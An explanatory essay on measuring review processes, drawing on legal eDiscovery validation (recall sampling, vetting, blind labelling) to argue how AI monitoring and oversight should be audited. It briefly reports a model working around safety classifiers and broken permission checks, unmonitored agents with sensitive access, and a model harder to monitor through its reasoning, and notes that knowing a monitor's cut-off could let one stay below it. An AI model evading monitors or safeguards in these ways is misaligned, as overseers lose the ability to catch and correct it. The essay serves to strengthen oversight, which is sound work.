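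Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. But if both people see the AI's answer first, they may both repeat its mistake, as the committees in Shi and colleagues' study often did.

American merger control comes closer to a full specification. When the US authorities investigate a merger in depth, they send the companies a "second request" for documents. The Department of Justice's model request requires a company to describe its search method in writing before using any software to find or eliminate documents. A company that uses predictive coding must also:

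- confirm that subject experts will review the seed set and the training rounds;
- supply recall, precision and confidence-level statistics, or an equivalent;
- let the department review samples of the documents that the algorithm classed as irrelevant.

These samples let an outsider examine discarded documents directly, which courts have often refused to allow. But the model request doesn't cover samples of the documents that human reviewers rejected, where most of the losses in the opioid litigation occurred. It also specifies "statistically significant" samples, a phrase that Grossman and Cormack criticise for causing confusion about margins of error. A prompt-based review has no seed set or training rounds, so only the request's more general requirements would clearly apply.

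The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also reviews mergers, used to ask for less. The consultancy KPMG describes an earlier FTC specification that required companies to name their software but not explain how they had used it. Companies could also answer after handing over the documents, when correcting the method would be expensive. The FTC's *Model Second Request* (2024) has new language on these disclosures.

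### Vetting a tool and validating a review

Vetting tests a tool in advance, on past tasks whose right answers are already known. Validation checks the result of one review. Vetting justifies more effort because many buyers can reuse the answers. According to Grossman and Cormack, six professional reviewers spent six weeks labelling the Bush emails for the 34 topics in the 2016 exercise. Few lawsuits could justify that expense to check one review.

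A firm can also vet a tool on one of its own finished reviews, but treating the old decisions as correct would be unfair to a better tool. Grossman and Cormack instead divide the documents into four groups, according to which of the two methods marked them relevant. An expert then labels 600 random documents from each group without knowing which group they came from. In a collection of one million, the results might be:

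| Marked relevant by | Documents | Relevant in sample of 600 | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30,000 | 540 | 27,000 |
| Old review only | 10,000 | 240 | 4,000 |
| New tool only | 15,000 | 360 | 9,000 |
| Neither | 945,000 | 1 | 1,575 |

Of the 41,575 relevant documents, the old review found about 31,000 (75%) and the new tool found 36,000 (87%). If the firm had treated the old review as correct, the new tool's recall would have been 75%, and all 15,000 documents that only the new tool had found would have counted as mistakes.

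The estimate for the last group is very uncertain because it depends on a single document. That makes both recall figures uncertain, but it hardly affects the comparison, because the new tool found about 36,000 relevant documents and the old review found about 31,000, regardless of how many relevant documents there were in total.

Success on one past task shows only that a tool can work. Grossman and Cormack suggest that a method might count as reliable if it matches or beats the recall of standard practice on at least 95% of tasks. To show this with 95% confidence, a tool would need to succeed on 59 typical tasks in a row. When they wrote the January 2021 version of their chapter, *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools*, they still knew of no organisation that certified tools, so buyers had to do their own vetting. Buyers should be wary of scripted demonstrations, most of which use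 some version of the Enron emails.

Vetting cannot show how a tool will perform with a new team on new material. Even a well-tested tool may need a different cut-off, as Google's mammography system did when researchers used it at new sites. Public test collections may also become less useful over time, because language models could have been trained on their documents and answers.

Validation uses the right material and the right people, but it comes late and usually relies on a small sample. It can also miss anything outside the review's boundaries. Grossman and Cormack's model protocol assumes somebody has already established that the collection is complete. A review could therefore score 85% recall even if nobody had copied the phone that held the most important messages. A good score may also reflect an easy request, so it is weak evidence of how well the same process will do next time.

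An auditor therefore needs both vetting and validation. Vetting gives reason to expect the process to work, based on more cases than a single review can provide. Validation shows whether this team achieved the expected result on this material.

When failures are very rare, as the worst failures of an AI system may be, random sampling would take millions of outputs, so more of the evidence has to come from tests with prepared examples. An auditor can make these tests more realistic by mixing known failures into the live stream of outputs, where the usual staff handle them without knowing which ones were planted. The share the staff catch measures how well the whole process works, provided these failures resemble real ones.

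### Who draws the sample and who judges it

The people who ran a process should not choose which of its results an auditor sees. The auditor needs a list of everything in scope, including items the monitor never examined, and should draw the sample after staff have made their decisions. If staff know in advance which items the auditor will check, they may take more care with those.

The lawyer who labels the sample in Grossman and Cormack's blind protocol needn't be a senior partner. Afterwards, the producing party gives its opponent a table with each document's identification number, the pile it came from and the lawyer's label. The opponent can then check the calculation, but it can't check the labels on documents it never sees.

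An AI developer faces a similar problem, because the people who understand its system best usually work for it. An outsider could draw the sample and keep the key that links each item to its pile, while the developer's experts label the items. A second expert from outside could then relabel some of them. Wide disagreement between the experts would show that the recall figure depends heavily on who judged. The outsider should also not use the monitoring model, or a closely related one, to supply the labels, because it could miss the same failures that the monitor missed.

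### Checking results or checking the process

Ahmadia and colleagues argue that a review's defensibility depends on measured performance and openness about the method, not on which technology the team chose. An audit of results can catch losses from any cause, including causes nobody thought to inspect. The customer-service company would learn that it was missing 29% of harmful conversations even if it did not know why.

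An audit of the settings, instructions, logs and staffing in an oversight process can find a gap before it does harm. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, the August 2026 risk report from the AI developer Anthropic includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A score based only on the agents that the monitor watched would not reveal such a gap, however large the sample.

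But a team can follow every rule and still do poor work. Its subject experts could check the whole seed set, as the Justice Department requires, and other reviewers could then reject a third of the relevant documents. Judges sometimes allow both kinds of check. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026) quotes a July 2026 ruling in which a US judge refused to change Uber's recall rate 11 days before its deadline but let the FTC inspect a random sample of Uber's training documents.

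How common failures are should largely determine whether an auditor puts more effort into measuring the results or examining the process. If a sample will contain dozens of failures, measuring the results is mostly enough. If it will probably contain none, a clean result is weak evidence, and the auditor has to rely more on inspecting the process and planting failures to see whether they are caught.

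### What developers report about their monitoring

AI developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's system card summary for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Unlike a monitor's score on a test set, this evidence comes from a process in actual use. But like a count of the documents a search found, a report of the cases monitoring caught puts no upper limit on how many it missed.

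Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related caveat in the change log. It said that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the limitations of OpenAI's monitoring.

Neither statement includes a monitor's score or a measure of how well the whole process performed. To measure the whole process, a developer would need to estimate how many such cases occurred, how many of them raised an alarm, and how many of those the staff recognised and stopped.

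Outside analysis of system cards can't supply these numbers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. It does not evaluate the models. A developer with excellent documentation might still have a monitor that misses most failures.

### Dividing the credit between tool and workflow

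Suppose an organisation replaces both its tool and its workflow, and recall rises from 40% to 90%. To find out how much of the gain came from the tool, it also tests the new tool with the old workflow and the old tool with the new workflow. The figures are invented.

| | Old workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 40% | 70% |
| New tool | 50% | 90% |

The new tool adds 10 points of recall with the old workflow and 20 with the new one. The new workflow adds 30 points with the old tool and 40 with the new one. The tool's supplier could truthfully claim 20 points, and a consultant who designed the workflow could claim 40. Their claims would total 60 points, but recall rose by only 50.

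The claims overlap because each change adds more when the organisation also makes the other. Separately, the changes add 10 and 30 points, a total of 40, but together they add 50. The extra 10 points are the interaction between tool and workflow, which might arise because the new tool finds difficult cases that only better-trained reviewers recognise. Because these points appear only when the organisation makes both changes, further measurement cannot assign them to either one.

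A rule can still divide them. One option is to average over the two possible orders of change:

tool's credit = (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

workflow's credit = (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 points

The credits now add up to 50. Economists call this rule the Shapley value. It also works for more than two components, but the number of possible orders grows quickly, from six with three components to 120 with five. With two components, the rule splits the interaction equally. That is a reasonable convention, but "the tool's share" has no single value until people agree on a rule.

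The size of the interaction also depends on whether we compare relative changes in recall or in missed cases. The new tool multiplies recall by nearly the same factor with either workflow (1.25 with the old one and about 1.29 with the new one). But it cuts missed cases by 17% with the old workflow, from 60 to 50 in every hundred, and by 67% with the new one, from 30 to 10.

A manager who has the old tool and the old workflow and can make only one change should compare 10 points with 30 rather than use the average. After changing the workflow, the manager should ask whether the remaining 20 points justify the tool's price.

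Most published comparisons, including the original Redgrave study, fill only two of the four cells. Cormack and Grossman calculated the other two for that study. With all four, averaging over the two possible orders of the changes gives about minus 7 points for switching to aiR and about plus 31 for removing human rejections. The minus 7 could be due to chance, and is partly due to the active-learning software selecting far more documents, so it doesn't show that aiR is the worse tool.

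Sampling error can easily hide an interaction. If each of the four recall figures had an independent margin of error of 10 points, the tool's average credit would also have a margin of 10 points, but the interaction would have a margin of 20, twice its size in this example. Testing all four combinations on the same documents would usually reduce the uncertainty, because some of the errors would cancel.

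### How far a safety argument can rely on a result

People also credit a measured result by relying on it in a safety argument, a case that a system's risks are acceptably low. A developer might argue that its AI agents are safe to use inside the company because monitoring would catch a dangerous action. In one risk assessment, Anthropic counts internal monitoring among its mitigations, rates the overall risk as "very low", and hopes to improve the monitoring's coverage.

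Such an argument needs the performance of the whole process. Suppose a company's agents would attempt 20 dangerous actions a year. A monitor catches 95% of those it sees, but it covers only 80% of the agents' work, and staff uphold 70% of the correct alarms. The process then catches

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 53%

About nine dangerous actions a year would get through, compared with one if the 95% applied to the whole process. The company should also use the lower end of the interval. A monitor that caught 19 of 20 test cases has a measured recall of 95%, but its true recall could plausibly be as low as 75%.

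Speed also matters when overseeing an AI agent. Lawyers can find a relevant email in the last week of a review and still hand it over, but an alarm comes too late if the agent has already deleted the files. When the goal is prevention, the measurement should count only the actions that staff stopped in time.

Reliance lapses when the process or the material no longer matches what somebody tested, but a change may leave part of the evidence intact:

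| Change | What needs a new test |
|---|---|
| Monitor's model, prompt or cut-off | The monitor's recall and the whole process |
| Reviewers, instructions or workload | The reviewers' decisions and the whole process, but not the monitor's own recall |
| A new group of agents or a new use | Coverage, and performance on the new material |
| A new version of the AI under watch | The monitor's recall, the reviewers' decisions and the whole process |
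| Discovery of a serious failure that the process missed | At least the stage that missed it |

A new version of the monitored AI is easy to overlook because the monitoring process hasn't changed. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more capable and better aligned, but it also acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Good results from monitoring an earlier model's reasoning would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same monitor and staff would do with Astra.

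Developers sometimes carry a conclusion over from one model to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the company had assessed another model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable argument about dangers that grow with capability, but it doesn't establish that a monitor tested on Fable 5 works equally well on Opus 5, because the failures of a similarly capable model may look different. A short test of the monitor on Opus 5 outputs would provide that evidence.

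Descriptions of safeguards also need dates. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it noted in the change log that the card had first described the initial version of its safeguards on AI development. Anyone who cites the card in a safety argument should therefore state which version of the card they are relying on.

### The objection from cost

Developers and law firms could object that a full specification costs too much and discourages improvement. If every new prompt requires another audit, a team may keep a bad prompt to avoid one. Suppliers also update their models often, and a buyer may have no way to keep the old version.

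The objection holds for specifications that forbid changes, but a specification can instead set rules for making them. With continuous active learning, for example, nobody can specify the final classifier in advance, but lawyers can specify how the software selects documents and retrains, and then measure the result. A specification for a monitor can let staff revise the prompt whenever they like, provided they keep each version and test it before relying on it.

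Testing a small change takes less work. A team can run the old and new versions on the same material and review mainly the items where they disagree, plus a smaller sample of the rest to look for failures that both miss. Even the full comparison of four groups takes only 2,400 labels, or 48 hours of work at 50 documents an hour. That is about 4% of the human time in the Redgrave study's active-learning arm.

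Ahmadia and colleagues recommend using the simplest mix of methods that meets the need, because every extra method makes a review harder to explain and validate. A simpler process also needs a shorter specification. Some details should stay confidential, since people who know a monitor's exact cut-off may find ways to stay below it. The company can show these details to an auditor without publishing them.

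A 2,400-document audit is harder to justify in a small review. If the collection has only 5,000 documents, labelling the audit sample takes almost half as long as reading everything. The team could read the whole collection instead, or take a smaller sample and rely less on the result.
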